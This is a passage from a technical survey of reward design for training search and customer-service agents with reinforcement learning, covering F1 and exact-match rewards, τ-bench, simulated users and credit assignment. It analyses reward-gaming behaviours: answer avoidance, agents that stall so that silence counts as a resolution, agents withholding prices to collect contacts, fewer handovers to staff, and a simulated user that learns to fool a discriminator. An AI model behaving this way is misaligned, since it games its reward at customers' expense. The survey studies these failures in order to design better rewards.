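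A limit of 8,192 tokens per rollout probably explains part of this. At the start of training, more than 60% of rollouts hit the limit before they gave an answer. Under exact match, a wrong answer scores 0, the same as hitting the limit, so training does little to push a model that rarely gets an answer exactly right to finish sooner. Under F1, many wrong answers score above 0. By the end of training, only about 1% of rollouts still hit the limit under either version of F1, compared with 10 to 36% under exact match, depending on the seed.

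### When F1 training led to missing answers

In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (February 2026), Xu, Lu and colleagues found the reverse with larger models. They followed the Search-R1 setup, with the same search engine and training questions, and trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters for 600 steps, using PPO with one rollout per question instead of GRPO. Training the larger model on F1 gave an average exact match of 0.391, compared with 0.422 for training on exact match. The F1-trained model scored lower even on F1, at 0.471 against 0.496.

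The F1 runs collapsed during training. When the average score dropped sharply, the share of rollouts that contained an answer dropped too, while the accuracy of the remaining answers stayed fairly stable. The model had stopped answering rather than become worse at it. Xu and colleagues call this answer avoidance and attribute it to the reward, which gives 0 for both a missing answer and a wrong one and so doesn't discourage the model from skipping the answer.

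They then subtracted a small penalty for leaving out either of the two main actions:

R = F1 − 0.1 × [no search] − 0.1 × [no answer]

Each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. A model that searches and gives a completely wrong answer earns 0, one that searches and gives no answer earns −0.1, and one that neither searches nor answers earns −0.2. A correct answer without a search earns 0.9.

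| Training reward | 7B, exact match | 7B, F1 | 3B, exact match | 3B, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.391 | 0.471 | 0.288 | 0.350 |
| Exact match | 0.422 | 0.496 | 0.297 | 0.352 |
| F1 with penalties | 0.429 | 0.525 | 0.321 | 0.400 |

The penalties stopped the collapse and made F1 training score higher than exact match for both models. But the lead is only 0.007 for the larger model, and Xu and colleagues give a single figure for each reward, not a range over several seeds. In the Leiden experiment, changing the seed alone moved the score by 0.03 to 0.05. Xu and colleagues also did not try exact match with the same penalties, so the table doesn't show whether F1 would still score higher if both rewards had them.

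Under GRPO, a 0.1 penalty for every missing answer would have the same effect as a 0.1 bonus for every answer given, because the two rewards differ by 0.1 in every rollout and subtracting the group average removes that difference. The format floor in the Leiden experiment is similar to this bonus, but it applies only to answers with an F1 of 0.

The penalty for skipping the search addresses another failure, in which the model stops searching but still answers every question. *MultiAgent-OPD* (2026) documents this failure in a system of cooperating agents whose search agent was trained with rewards for the final answer. Between steps 300 and 400, the share of attempts without any search rose from 0.5% to 100%. The share that produced an answer rose from about half to 99.3%, but exact match fell from 26.0% to 21.8%.

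Which action the penalty discourages also matters. *PiCA* (2026) combined F1 with a penalty for every search to make the model more efficient. This sped up learning at first, but performance collapsed after step 100.

### Possible reasons for the disagreement

A wrong answer and a missing one both score 0, but this tie can't fully explain answer avoidance. F1 is never negative, so answering never earns less than not answering, and any chance of a shared word makes answering the better choice. Exact match has the same tie and gives a 0 more often, so if the tie were the cause, training with exact match should lead to at least as much answer avoidance.

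Training with an exact-match reward can make a model less willing to abstain. *EchoSpec* (2026) reports this effect in a 7-billion-parameter model trained with the Search-R1 method. The researchers had deleted the evidence for the test questions, so declining to answer was the right response. The model's abstention rate fell from 47% to between 3% and 14% within 100 steps, depending on the seed, which is consistent with a reward that doesn't penalize wrong guesses.

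Xu and colleagues also saw refusals under exact match, in a separate experiment where the prompt told the model to reason at length before each action. Training collapsed with that prompt, and the model produced repeated reasoning markers, failed searches and replies saying it could not answer. Answer avoidance therefore looks more like a symptom of unstable training than a strategy that F1 in particular rewards.

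Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword*, propose an explanation for that instability. They used GRPO with F1 as the reward, given only if the output had the correct format. In their standard setup, a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed at step 58 of 205, and a 3-billion-parameter model at step 292 of 410. The text first turned into a mixture of letters and symbols, then into endless repetition. Negative advantages had outweighed positive ones for almost all of training. The researchers argue that the updates kept pushing the model away from fluent text that happened to end in a wrong answer, and that there were too few successes to offset this.

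Wu and colleagues then reduced the penalty on useful searches in failed rollouts, gave positive and negative advantages equal weight at the answer step, and stopped training the model on the marker that opens its reasoning. With these changes, the models no longer collapsed, although the reward was still based on F1. This shows that F1 training can be stable without a penalty for missing answers. Because they made several changes together, the imbalance may not have been the only cause of the collapse.

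The training algorithm may account for part of the disagreement. PPO does not compare rollouts within a group, so a question that the model always fails can still produce an update. The experiment by Xu and colleagues therefore lacks what may have been the main advantage of partial credit in the Leiden experiment. Larger models also start with a higher success rate (30.4% for the untrained model in the Search-R1 study), so groups in which every rollout gets the same score are rarer even under GRPO.

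The two experiments also differ in length of training. Xu and colleagues describe the first 250 steps of their F1 runs as stable, while the main comparison in the Leiden experiment ended at step 180 and its longest run at about 310. Steps in the two experiments are not equivalent because the batch sizes differ, but the Leiden runs may have ended before a collapse could happen. The one warning sign was a deep drop in test accuracy between steps 130 and 190 in the plain F1 run with seed 43. Accuracy then recovered, and the table of best scores does not show the drop.

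Other experiments with models of 3 to 8 billion parameters don't settle the matter:

- R1-Searcher also found F1 better than exact match with a 7-billion-parameter model, though Jayadas and colleagues point out that this was a side experiment with a single seed.
- Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on F1 alone, without bonuses or penalties, in one of their tests. It reached an average exact match of 0.374, so a collapse is not inevitable.
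- Zhao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on exact match with GRPO and reached an average of 49.5%, on a different set of tests. They did not try F1, but the result shows that exact match can work well under GRPO once the model is large enough and the documents are complete.
- Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a practitioner's account of training on a small budget, describes a search agent that collapsed under F1 alone but not under a reward with several parts.

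Partial credit seems most useful when exact matches are rare and the algorithm compares rollouts within a group. With a larger model, the choice between F1 and exact match may matter less than whether training stays stable. Researchers could test this directly by training the same model with both PPO and GRPO on each reward, with and without the penalties. They would use several seeds and continue training well past the point where earlier runs collapsed.

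### Comparing training curves

During training, developers usually watch the average reward, but it can't show which of two reward functions works better because each uses its own scale. Early in the Leiden experiment, all three versions of the model gave exactly matching answers in 4.5 to 4.8% of rollouts, but their average rewards were 0.045 for exact match, 0.072 for F1 and 0.113 for F1 with the floor.

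The difference remained later in training. The highest values that each run with seed 44 reached were:

| Training reward | Highest average reward | Highest exact-match rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.216 | 21.6% |
| F1 | 0.314 | 21.9% |
| F1 with floor | 0.358 | 20.5% |

The run with the highest reward had the lowest rate of exact matches, because the floor gives a reward of 0.1 to wrong answers in the right format. Suppose 5 of 100 rollouts are correct, and 60 are wrong and share no words with the reference but follow the format. The average reward with the floor is then 0.05 + 0.06 = 0.11. If the model also learns to format the remaining 35 wrong answers, the average rises to 0.145, although still only 5 answers are correct.

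Penalties lower the training reward curve, but under GRPO the curve's level does not affect learning, because adding 0.1 to every reward raises the curve and leaves every advantage unchanged. Jayadas and colleagues therefore ranked their models by exact match on the test questions instead of by training reward.

Even with a single reward function, the average score can hide a change in behaviour. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, the model stopped answering, but the falling score alone could also have meant that its answers were getting worse. Only the separate curves for the answer rate and the accuracy of the answers given showed which had happened.

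## Deciding whether a whole conversation achieved its purpose

A search agent trained on exact match or F1 gets a complete question at the start, but customers rarely write one. A customer might start with "I want to send something back", name the headphones in the second message, and mention in the fourth that the receipt is lost. No single reference answer covers such a conversation, so the reward designer has to decide what the customer wanted and whether they had it by the end.

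### Twenty points for success, minus one per turn

Developers of dialogue systems faced this problem long before large language models. Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016), in *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, trained a telephone system that recommended restaurants in Cambridge. They scored each conversation as

R = 20 × [success] − N

where the bracket is 1 for a successful conversation and 0 otherwise, and N is the number of turns. *A Benchmarking Environment for Reinforcement Learning Based Task Oriented Dialogue Management* (2017) uses the same formula, with a limit of 25 turns.

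Each extra question subtracts one point and success adds 20, so asking raises the expected reward only if it increases the chance of success by more than 5 percentage points. Suppose the customer has bought two pairs of headphones. If the assistant is 80% sure which pair he means and a question would settle it, asking raises the expected reward by 0.2 × 20 − 1 = 3 points. If the assistant is 97% sure, asking lowers the expected reward by 0.4 points (0.03 × 20 − 1 = −0.4), and the policy learns to go ahead without asking. Skipping the question is sensible when the customer wants to know a delivery date and riskier when he wants to cancel an order, but the formula treats both cases alike.

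The formula also determines when to give up. When a conversation is heading for failure, ten more turns are worthwhile only if they raise the chance of success above 50%. A success on the 25th turn scores −5, which is lower than the −1 for a failure on the first turn. *Reward Shaping with Recurrent Neural Networks for Speeding up On-Line Policy Learning* (2015) points out that changing the reward in this way changes which policy is best, so a turn penalty affects more than the speed of learning.

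Under GRPO, which came later, the per-turn penalty can matter even more. Suppose five rollouts all succeed, but the first takes four turns and the others take five. The rewards are 16, 15, 15, 15 and 15, so the first rollout gets an advantage of +2.0 and the others get −0.5 each. These are the same advantages as if the first had succeeded and the other four had failed.

In *Policy optimization to align the fidelity and efficiency of reasoning agents*, Curuksu (2024) added a penalty for wrong guesses. The assistant had to work out which of six requests a simulated user was making. It earned 5 points for a right guess, lost 5 for a wrong one and lost 1 at every step, with no extra penalty for asking a clarifying question. If the user's next message would remove all doubt, these values make guessing worthwhile only when the assistant is more than 5/6 (about 83%) sure. The full reward also scored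 the details that the assistant asked for. Over 30,000 simulated conversations, the success rate rose from 68% in the first 5,000 to 99% in the last 5,000.

All these formulas require knowing whether the conversation succeeded. In an example from Su and colleagues, a paid tester had to find an expensive English restaurant and ask for its phone number and address. He asked only for the number, got it and rated the call a success. The automatic check recorded a failure because the system had never mentioned the address. One earlier remedy was to train only on conversations where the tester's rating matched the automatic check. This wastes data, and it can't work with ordinary callers because nobody has written down what they want.

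### Reading success from a database

With a simulated user, the designer writes the goal first. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built a widely used version of this arrangement at Sierra, a company that makes customer-service agents. The simulated customer receives a hidden instruction with an identity, a request and some preferences. The assistant sees only what the customer writes. It has a document with the company's rules and a set of tools for reading and changing a database of orders or flight bookings. When the customer ends the conversation, a program computes

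r = r_action × r_output

In one of the 115 retail tasks, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The first factor is 1 if the final database matches one in which only the bottle has been returned. The second is 1 if the assistant's messages contain the strings "54.04" and "41.64". The wording, the order of the questions and the number of lookups do not affect either factor.

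This works only if each task has exactly one correct final state. Yao and colleagues therefore ran every retail task more than 40 times with a GPT-4 agent and checked the ones with low success rates for ambiguous instructions.

They acknowledge that a score of 1 doesn't guarantee success. For example, an assistant may return the bottle without asking the customer to confirm, which breaks the company's rules but produces the same final database. Like cover exact match, the string check also accepts a wrong answer that happens to contain the required string. When the rules forbid what the customer wants, the correct final database may be the unchanged one, so an assistant that does nothing can pass the first check.

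Yao and colleagues also measured reliability with pass^k, the chance that an assistant succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. They estimate it from c successes in n attempts as C(c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With six successes in eight attempts, pass^2 is 15/28, or 54%, while the chance of at least one success in two attempts is 96%. GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single attempts at the retail tasks, and its pass^8 was about 25%. If every task had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been 0.61⁸, or 2%. The model must therefore have solved some tasks almost every time and others rarely, and such tasks give GRPO little to learn from.

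*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added technical support for mobile phones, where the customer also has to act. The simulated user has 30 tools of its own, for example to check the status bar or turn off airplane mode. Success in this domain depends on the phone's final state, such as whether mobile data works. The models tested scored about 20 percentage points lower when they had to guide a user than when they controlled all the tools themselves.

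The current version, τ³-bench, dates from March 2026, according to the entry *Τ bench* on systems-analysis.ru. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* announcement describes a new banking domain in which the assistant has to search 698 documents for the right rules and tools. The reward still depends on changes to the database. GPT-5.2, the best model at the time, succeeded in about 25% of these tasks, and in 40% when it was given the necessary documents, so finding the documents was only part of the difficulty.

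Sierra also corrected tasks in the older domains after outside audits found wrong expected actions and ambiguous instructions. In a benchmark, a wrong expected action lowers every careful model's score. It does more harm in training, because the policy gets a 0 each time it does the right thing on that task and a 1 if it learns the mistake. *TAU-bench Airline*, a public leaderboard for the airline tasks hosted at Princeton, had a different problem. Its maintainers removed one agent's results in December 2025 because the agent's worked examples included tasks from the test set.

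*T1-Bench* (2026) adapts the method to tasks that span several kinds of service. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) adapts it by reporting the two factors of the score separately, which shows whether an assistant took the wrong action or failed to tell the customer something.

### One point for complete success

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MUA-RL*, turned τ-bench into a training environment. Their reward is 1 if the assistant completes the whole task and 0 otherwise, with no penalty for length. Many earlier rewards for tool use gave partial credit for correct formatting, for choosing the right tool or for calls that ran without errors.

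They give two arguments for rewarding only the result. First, many different conversations can lead to the right result, and rewarding particular steps would favour some of them for no good reason. Second, an assistant can't earn points from well-formed but useless tool calls if only the result counts. They also expect complicated rewards to discourage the model from trying things out.

The researchers first trained three Qwen3 models to imitate about 2,000 example conversations. They then trained the models using GRPO with eight rollouts per task. GPT-4o played the customer, and each conversation could last at most 30 turns. As in Search-R1, the researchers masked all text the policy had not written, including the customer's messages. The table gives success rates in percent for the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters.

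| Test | Original model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench retail | 47.6 | 58.9 | 72.6 |
| τ-bench airline | 18.5 | 36.0 | 46.5 |
| τ²-bench retail | 50.2 | 58.2 | 67.3 |
| τ²-bench airline | 23.5 | 31.1 | 45.4 |
| τ²-bench telecom | 24.8 | 19.3 | 28.3 |
| BFCL-V3, multi-turn tool use | 19.6 | 26.0 | 28.4 |
| ACEBench, agent tasks | 72.5 | 76.6 | 82.5 |

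The gains in the first two rows probably overstate what the model learned. The training set had 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, as many as the entire benchmark contains, so the test tasks seem to have been in the training set. The τ²-bench versions of these domains have the same numbers of tasks, with changed tools and stricter checks, and may also overlap with the training set. In the telecom domain, which was new to the model, imitation lowered the score, but reinforcement learning then raised it to 3.5 points above the original model's, a gain of about four of the 114 tasks. This improvement is much smaller than the one in retail.

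The experiment shows that a model can learn from a pass-or-fail score for a whole conversation alone, at least after imitation has given it some early successes. The share of tasks on which all eight rollouts failed decreased during training. The experiment doesn't test the argument for a plain reward, because Zhao, Wang and colleagues trained no model with partial credit for comparison.

The researchers also left out the second factor of τ-bench's score, which requires the assistant to mention certain information, because they had found that it got in the way of learning to use the tools. Without it, the reward works for actions but not for giving information. The assistant could tell the customer who wants to know both savings two wrong amounts, and the rollout would still earn a 1 as long as only the bottle was returned. A customer who asks only how long he has to return his headphones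 needs no change to the database, so any answer would earn a 1.

During training, the assistant also handed fewer conversations to a human. Zhao, Wang and colleagues see this as a gain in efficiency, and it may be, since the assistant was solving more tasks. But a handover that isn't the expected outcome earns 0, the same as a failed attempt, so the reward discourages handovers just as exact match discourages answering "I could not find it".

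### The simulated user as part of the reward

The simulated customer affects which behaviour earns the reward. Curuksu showed this by training the simulated customer together with the assistant. For each request, the customer could choose among five prepared wordings, and it learned to pick those the assistant understood best. The average number of steps needed to identify the request fell from 1.8 to 1.3, and all of the last 5,000 conversations succeeded. Curuksu argues that people who use a chatbot regularly also learn which words work. However, first-time customers have not yet learned them.

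Over-helpful simulated users can also teach an assistant to guess. In the example of the customer with two pairs of headphones, suppose success earns 20 points, an extra turn carries a penalty of 1, and the assistant is 80% sure which pair he means. Asking first gives 20 − 1 = 19. If the simulated customer always notices a wrong guess and corrects it in one extra turn, guessing gives an average of 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 19 = 19.8, so the assistant learns to guess. If real customers notice only half of the mistakes, guessing gives 0.8 × 20 + 0.1 × 19 = 17.9, and asking would have been better. Guessing is better here only if customers catch more than about 79% of the mistakes.

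Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, note that simulated users in earlier training setups often received the assistant's intended meaning in coded form instead of reading its message. An assistant could therefore express itself badly and still succeed. In their own setup, the user's side has to extract the meaning from the text before a program compares it with the goal.

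The simulated user's mood also served as a reward, with +1 for a positive reaction, 0 for a neutral one and −1 for a negative one. Before training with these rewards, a 3-billion-parameter model had a task success rate of 54.7%. Training on mood alone lowered it to 49.0%, and the assistant left out or invented details more often. Training on success alone raised the rate to 56.9%, and training on both raised it to 58.0%. With a different base model, training on mood alone slightly improved success, so rewarding mood doesn't always reduce it.

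Simulated users also make plain mistakes. Barres and colleagues found errors in 40% of simulated retail conversations, and errors they considered critical in 12%. The rates were 16% and 6% in the telecom domain, where the simulated user's tools limit what it can do. If every critical error turned a success into a failure, even a perfect assistant would fail 12% of the retail rollouts, and 64% of groups of eight (1 − 0.88⁸) would contain at least one such failure. When a group contains exactly one, the failed rollout gets an advantage of −2.6 and the others get +0.4, so the update strongly discourages the assistant's correct behaviour because of the user's mistake.

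*Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, October 2026) compared simulated users with recorded conversations between people and chatbots. Real users revealed 56% of what they eventually asked for in their first message, while two models instructed to play a user revealed 70 to 77%. GPT-5.6 Sol, also instructed to play a user, wrote a median of 83 words per piece of information, compared with 34 for real users. An assistant trained with simulated users like these rarely has to ask for missing information.

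Models trained to imitate users' messages sound more natural, but they often wander off the task or stop before they have explained it. Gul and colleagues took such a model with 8 billion parameters and continued training it with GRPO. Its reward was

r = quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination)

Quality is 0 if the simulated user copies its instructions, repeats itself or starts to act as the assistant, and 1 otherwise. Coverage is the share of the detailed goal that the simulated user communicates. It sees only a summary of that goal, which is meant to keep it from paraphrasing its instructions. Termination rewards it for ending the conversation once it has covered everything and penalises it for ending earlier. Naturalness is 1 if a separate model, the discriminator, classifies the messages as a real user's.

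The researchers retrained the discriminator every 25 steps because the simulated user learned to fool a fixed one within 75 steps by writing fewer, longer messages. The table shows how often the simulated users passed at least one of three naturalness tests after training.

| Naturalness reward | Passed a naturalness test |
|---|---|
| Retrained discriminator | 71.8% |
| None | 42.0% |
| Model judge, comparison with a real conversation | 24.5% |
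| Model judge, rating from 1 to 5 | 14.0% |
| Fixed discriminator | 11.3% |

Three of the four naturalness rewards made the user less natural than no such reward at all.

Gul and colleagues call a conversation valid if it passes one of these three tests, covers at least 80% of the goal, ends properly and meets the quality conditions. With their simulated user, UserLM-2.0, 46.2% of conversations were valid, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulated user, 6.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 80.2% for real conversations. Requiring only one of the three tests is lenient, and a discriminator trained to recognise UserLM-2.0 gave its conversations an average probability of 9.4% of being real. When the goal had seven parts, 12.6% of conversations were valid. The training data also came from ordinary chats without tools or databases, so UserLM-2.0 isn't a ready replacement for the customer in τ-bench.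 The study didn't evaluate assistants trained with these simulated users.

Another approach is to make the simulated customer deliberately difficult. *RL-ADA* (Narayanan, Rajgarhia and Mukherji, 2026) trained a banking assistant and a simulated customer against each other. The customer earned points for sounding realistic while leading the assistant to choose the wrong tool. On 12 test scenarios, the assistant's tool choices went from 75% to 100% correct, and the share of conversations that met all the criteria rose from 25% to 50%. Outright failures stayed at 33%, but they now came from procedural errors such as skipping a required check. Twelve scenarios are too few for firm conclusions, and training with customers who try to be misunderstood may teach an assistant to ask more questions than ordinary customers need.

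### Sales and contact details

With real customers there is no hidden goal to check against, but a company may record what happened afterwards. A sale is a clear event that the company can record without a survey. But it is an imperfect reward, because some customers would have bought the headphones anyway, and others buy them under pressure and send them back. Counting sales only after the returns period ends would exclude the returned purchases, but it would delay the reward by weeks.

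Customers leave contact details for the sales team sooner and more often than they buy, but a contact is worth less than a sale. An assistant can collect more email addresses by refusing to give a price until the customer provides an address, and some of those addresses will be false.

Both outcomes are also hard to use with GRPO, because a real customer can't repeat the same conversation eight times as a simulated one can. The company would have to compare each result with a prediction for that kind of customer, or train a reward model on past sales. Even if conversations could be repeated, a sales rate of 2% would leave about 85% of groups of eight without a sale.

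Randomly assigning customers to two versions of the assistant gives a fair comparison of their average sales, but it needs many customers. Detecting a rise from 2.0% to 2.2% would take about 80,000 conversations per version at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power.

### Resolved because the customer stopped writing

In customer service, a conversation achieves its purpose when the case is resolved. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that a live version of their system could replace the model judge's final score with records of resolutions, repeat calls and handovers to staff, but they have not tested this.

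The meaning of a resolution depends on who or what records it. The customer can confirm that the problem is solved, an employee can close the case, or software can close it after a period of silence. Silence is an attractive reward because it scores every conversation without any work. Suppose the shop counts a case as resolved if the customer doesn't write again within 72 hours.

| What happened | Recorded as | Problem solved? |
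|---|---|---|
| The customer got the right answer and left | Resolved | Yes |
| He believed "30 days" and missed the deadline | Resolved | No |
| He gave up after the third misunderstanding | Resolved | No |
| He phoned the shop instead | Resolved | No |
| He wrote back to say thank you | Unresolved | Yes |

These errors depend on what the assistant says, so they don't average out over many conversations as random errors would. Of 100 customers who hear "14 days", perhaps ten write back to ask for an exception, while two of the 100 who hear "30 days, no problem" write again. The correct answer then has a resolution rate of 90% and the wrong one 98%, so this reward favours the same mistake as a satisfaction survey.

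A longer waiting period would catch the customer who comes back after a month. It would also delay the reward until the policy had changed, and count more unrelated messages as failures unless the shop matched them by order number. The shop would have to link its telephone and chat records to catch the customer who phoned.

Handovers need their own score. If a handover counts as unresolved and earns 0, an assistant that can't solve the problem does better by stalling, since some customers will give up and count as resolved. Let a handover earn a instead, let silence earn 1, and let a customer who returns with the same problem cost λ. If a share s of the customers with unsolved problems come back, stalling earns (1 − s) − sλ on average. This is less than a only if

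λ > (1 − a)/s − 1

If a = 0.3 and half of these customers come back, the penalty has to exceed 0.4. If only one in five comes back, it has to exceed 2.5. The shop can't read s from its records, because customers who gave up look the same there as customers who got what they needed. It could estimate s by contacting a random sample of the silent customers and checking the answers they received against the returns page.

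## Dividing a final score among the turns

Because an outcome reward gives every step of a rollout the same credit, it can reward mistakes and penalise good steps. Suppose an assistant asks a customer which of two pairs of headphones he wants to return, searches the delivery page by mistake and tells him he has 30 days. It then opens the returns page and corrects the answer to 14 days. If this is the only successful rollout of five, the wasted search and the wrong answer each get a credit of +2.0, as do the good question and the correction. In a failed rollout that opens with the same question, the question gets −0.5.

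These errors average out over enough rollouts. A search that has no effect on the result turns up about equally often in successes and failures, so its positive and negative advantages roughly cancel. But this takes many rollouts, and longer conversations require more. Credit assignment methods try to learn the same thing from fewer rollouts by scoring individual steps, which requires scores that reflect what each step contributed.

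### Scoring a search by the evidence it finds

Searches are easier to score than most other steps because a program can check what they returned. For *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) from the University of Edinburgh and Huawei built 14,000 training questions from linked facts in Wikipedia. They recorded each question's subquestions and the passages that answer them. One question is which dynasty the father of Burma's monarch of 1171–1174 belonged to. Answering it requires three facts: the monarch was Naratheinkha, his father was Narathu, and Narathu belonged to the Pagan dynasty.

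Evidence coverage is the share of subquestions for which the rollout has retrieved all the necessary passages:

φ(t) = subquestions covered after search t / all subquestions

In one rollout, the first search returned the passages for the first and third facts but not the one that names the father, so coverage was 2/3. A search earns the amount by which it raises coverage above its previous maximum:

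e(t) = max(0, φ(t) − highest earlier φ)

The first search therefore earns 2/3. A second search that finds the missing passage would earn 1/3, and a repeat of the first search would earn nothing.

The researchers also tried a stricter version, which counts a fact only after the rollout has found the facts it depends on. The same first search then earns 1/3, and the search that finds the father earns 2/3. A simpler score, answer match, gives 1 to the first search whose results contain the reference answer. It doesn't require annotated subquestions, but a search can earn the 1 by returning an irrelevant page that contains the answer.

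### Adding a bonus or crediting the search

Huang and colleagues compared two ways of using these scores. One adds them to the reward for the whole rollout:

R = F1 + 0.25 × (sum of all e(t))

GRPO then turns R into a single advantage for every token. The other way leaves the reward at F1 and adds credit only to the tokens of the search query:

A(query) = A(F1) + 0.5 × c × (e − group mean) / group standard deviation

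Here the group is all the searches at the same position (all the first searches, for example) in the rollouts for one question. The factor c is the length of the whole search command divided by the length of the query inside it.

The difference is clearest when every answer is wrong. Each of the five rollouts in the table consists of one search followed by an answer with an F1 of 0. The values in the table use the population standard deviation and c = 1.

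| Evidence found | F1 only, all tokens | Bonus in the total, all tokens | Credit to the search, query | Credit to the search, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 0 | +1.75 | +0.88 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 0 | +0.50 | +0.25 | 0 |
| None (three rollouts) | 0 | −0.75 | −0.38 | 0 |

Adding the bonus to the total makes the best query more likely, but it also makes the wrong answer that followed more likely. As with the format floor, lowering the weight below 0.25 wouldn't help when all the answers score the same. Giving the bonus only to the search turn encourages the query without also making the wrong answer more likely.

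The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, using GRPO with five rollouts per question. They tested it on 3,197 questions from seven datasets. Training on F1 alone gave an average F1 of 51.25%.

| Score for a search | Bonus in the total | Credit to the search | Credit shuffled among searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence coverage | 52.64 | 54.34 | 52.22 |
| Coverage with dependencies | 52.82 | 52.96 | not tested |
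| Answer match | 52.66 | 53.51 | 50.39 |

Crediting the search did better with all three scores, though barely with the stricter version of coverage. The benefit was largest for questions that require several facts, where crediting searches for coverage raised F1 from 46.26% to 51.07%. On simpler questions, it raised F1 from 56.65% to 57.88%.

The last column of the table shows the results of a test of whether the credit has to reach the right search. Huang and colleagues shuffled the credits among rollouts at the same search step, so a query that found nothing could receive the credit of one that found two facts. This lowered F1 by 2.1 points for coverage and 3.1 points for answer match. The total credit stayed the same, so the gain over shuffled credit can't come simply from stronger updates to the queries. Shuffling also left some credits in place by chance, which may be why shuffled coverage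 still scored slightly above training on F1 alone.

However, Huang and colleagues report no repeated training runs, and one comparison suggests that chance may matter. The two versions of coverage differed in only about 4% of 7,680 sampled training rollouts. Each differing rollout also changes the credit of others in its group, but a final gap of 1.4 points is still surprisingly large for such similar scores. Crediting the search beat adding coverage to the total by only slightly more, 1.7 points.

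Coverage credit worked better in groups whose answers had different F1 scores than in groups whose answers tied, even though F1 produces no update in tied groups. F1 reached 54.02% when the researchers restricted the credit to groups with different scores, compared with 52.07% when they restricted it to tied groups. One likely reason is that rollouts with tied answers often find the same evidence. The total credit for coverage with dependencies differed between rollouts in only 63 of 332 tied groups from short training runs.

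On 1,200 separate questions, the model trained with coverage credit found 32.0% of the evidence on average, up from 27.5% with F1 alone, and made only slightly more searches. When the two models had found the same share of the evidence, neither gave consistently better answers. The credit seems to have improved the model's searching but not its use of the results, which is to be expected when the credit goes only to the query.

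Coverage can also reward unnecessary searches. For a question about where the historian Robert A. Rosenstone is a professor, one passage named the California Institute of Technology, but the annotation also listed a second passage. The model trained with coverage credit found the first passage and then searched again for the second. In training, that extra search would have earned half the available credit.

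Some searches only set up later steps. *TRACE* (2026) points out that a search may return only a list of links, and that the correct answer becomes more likely only when the model opens one. The method scores each turn by how much more likely the correct answer becomes, plus a discounted share of the progress over the next few turns. A search that leads to the right page therefore receives some credit for what the page contains.

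### Information gain in a conversation

In a conversation, a good search query often depends on earlier messages. If the customer asks "And the other pair?", the assistant has to turn this into a query about the returns period for the second pair of headphones. Mo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Conversational Search with Contextualized Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded such queries without reference rewrites or annotated passages:

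R = answer score + 0.5 × (information gain + action score)

Information gain is the highest overlap between the reference answer and the passages retrieved by any single search in the rollout. For long answers the overlap is F1, and for short ones it is 1 if the passages contain the answer and 0 otherwise. The action score applies to turns where annotators marked whether the model should answer, ask for clarification or decline. It is 1 if the model makes the right choice and −0.5 if it makes the wrong one.

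With a 7-billion-parameter model, removing information gain from the reward lowered F1 from 40.3% to 37.8% on TopiOCQA, a dataset with short answers, and also worsened the search results. On CORAL, which has long answers, F1 fell from 28.9% to 14.8%, but a model judge's score fell only from 46.8 to 44.7. Much of the F1 drop may therefore reflect the length or wording of the answers.

After training with the action score, the model asked for clarification on 83% of the turns that called for it, compared with under 4% without the score. Declining was harder to learn, and the model declined on only 12% of the turns where it should have.

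Mo and colleagues add information gain to the total reward, so all steps in the rollout share the credit. Because only the best search counts, a useless search alongside a good one does not lower the reward. They did not test crediting each search individually, which worked better in the Edinburgh experiment.

### Extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

A bonus for intermediate steps, like a penalty for each turn, can change which policy earns the most. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 how to avoid this with potential-based shaping. The designer chooses a function Φ, called the potential, that estimates how promising each state is. A step from state s to state s′ then earns an extra reward of

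γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Over an episode with T steps, the discounted extra rewards are

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of the intermediate states cancel. If the final potential is zero, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. No policy can change it, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

The coverage increments have this form, with Φ equal to coverage and γ equal to 1, but they don't meet the condition on the final potential because they add up to the coverage at the end of the rollout, which the policy can change. With a weight of 0.25, a rollout with a perfect answer and no annotated evidence earns 1. A rollout with all the evidence and an answer with an F1 of 0.8 earns 0.8 + 0.25 = 1.05, so the worse answer gets the higher reward. The shop might prefer the second rollout because it can show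 its sources, but then evidence is part of the goal and not only an aid to learning.

Such reversals were rare in practice. Huang and colleagues applied the weight of 0.25 to saved rollouts and compared pairs with different F1 scores. Coverage with dependencies reversed the order of 0.57% of these pairs, and answer match reversed 1.49%. At this weight, a rollout with a perfect answer always ranks above one with an F1 of 0.

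A designer could restore the guarantee by subtracting the accumulated coverage when the model gives its final answer. But under GRPO with one advantage per rollout, the extra rewards would then add up to zero in every rollout, so the advantages would be the same as without them. This kind of shaping can help only if the algorithm takes into account when each reward arrives, as PPO can with its second network.

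Crediting a search only with its own increment uses the timing, but the 1999 result doesn't cover this method because the update no longer follows the episode's total reward. The guarantee also applies only to the best possible policy, not the one a limited training run reaches.

### The user's next message

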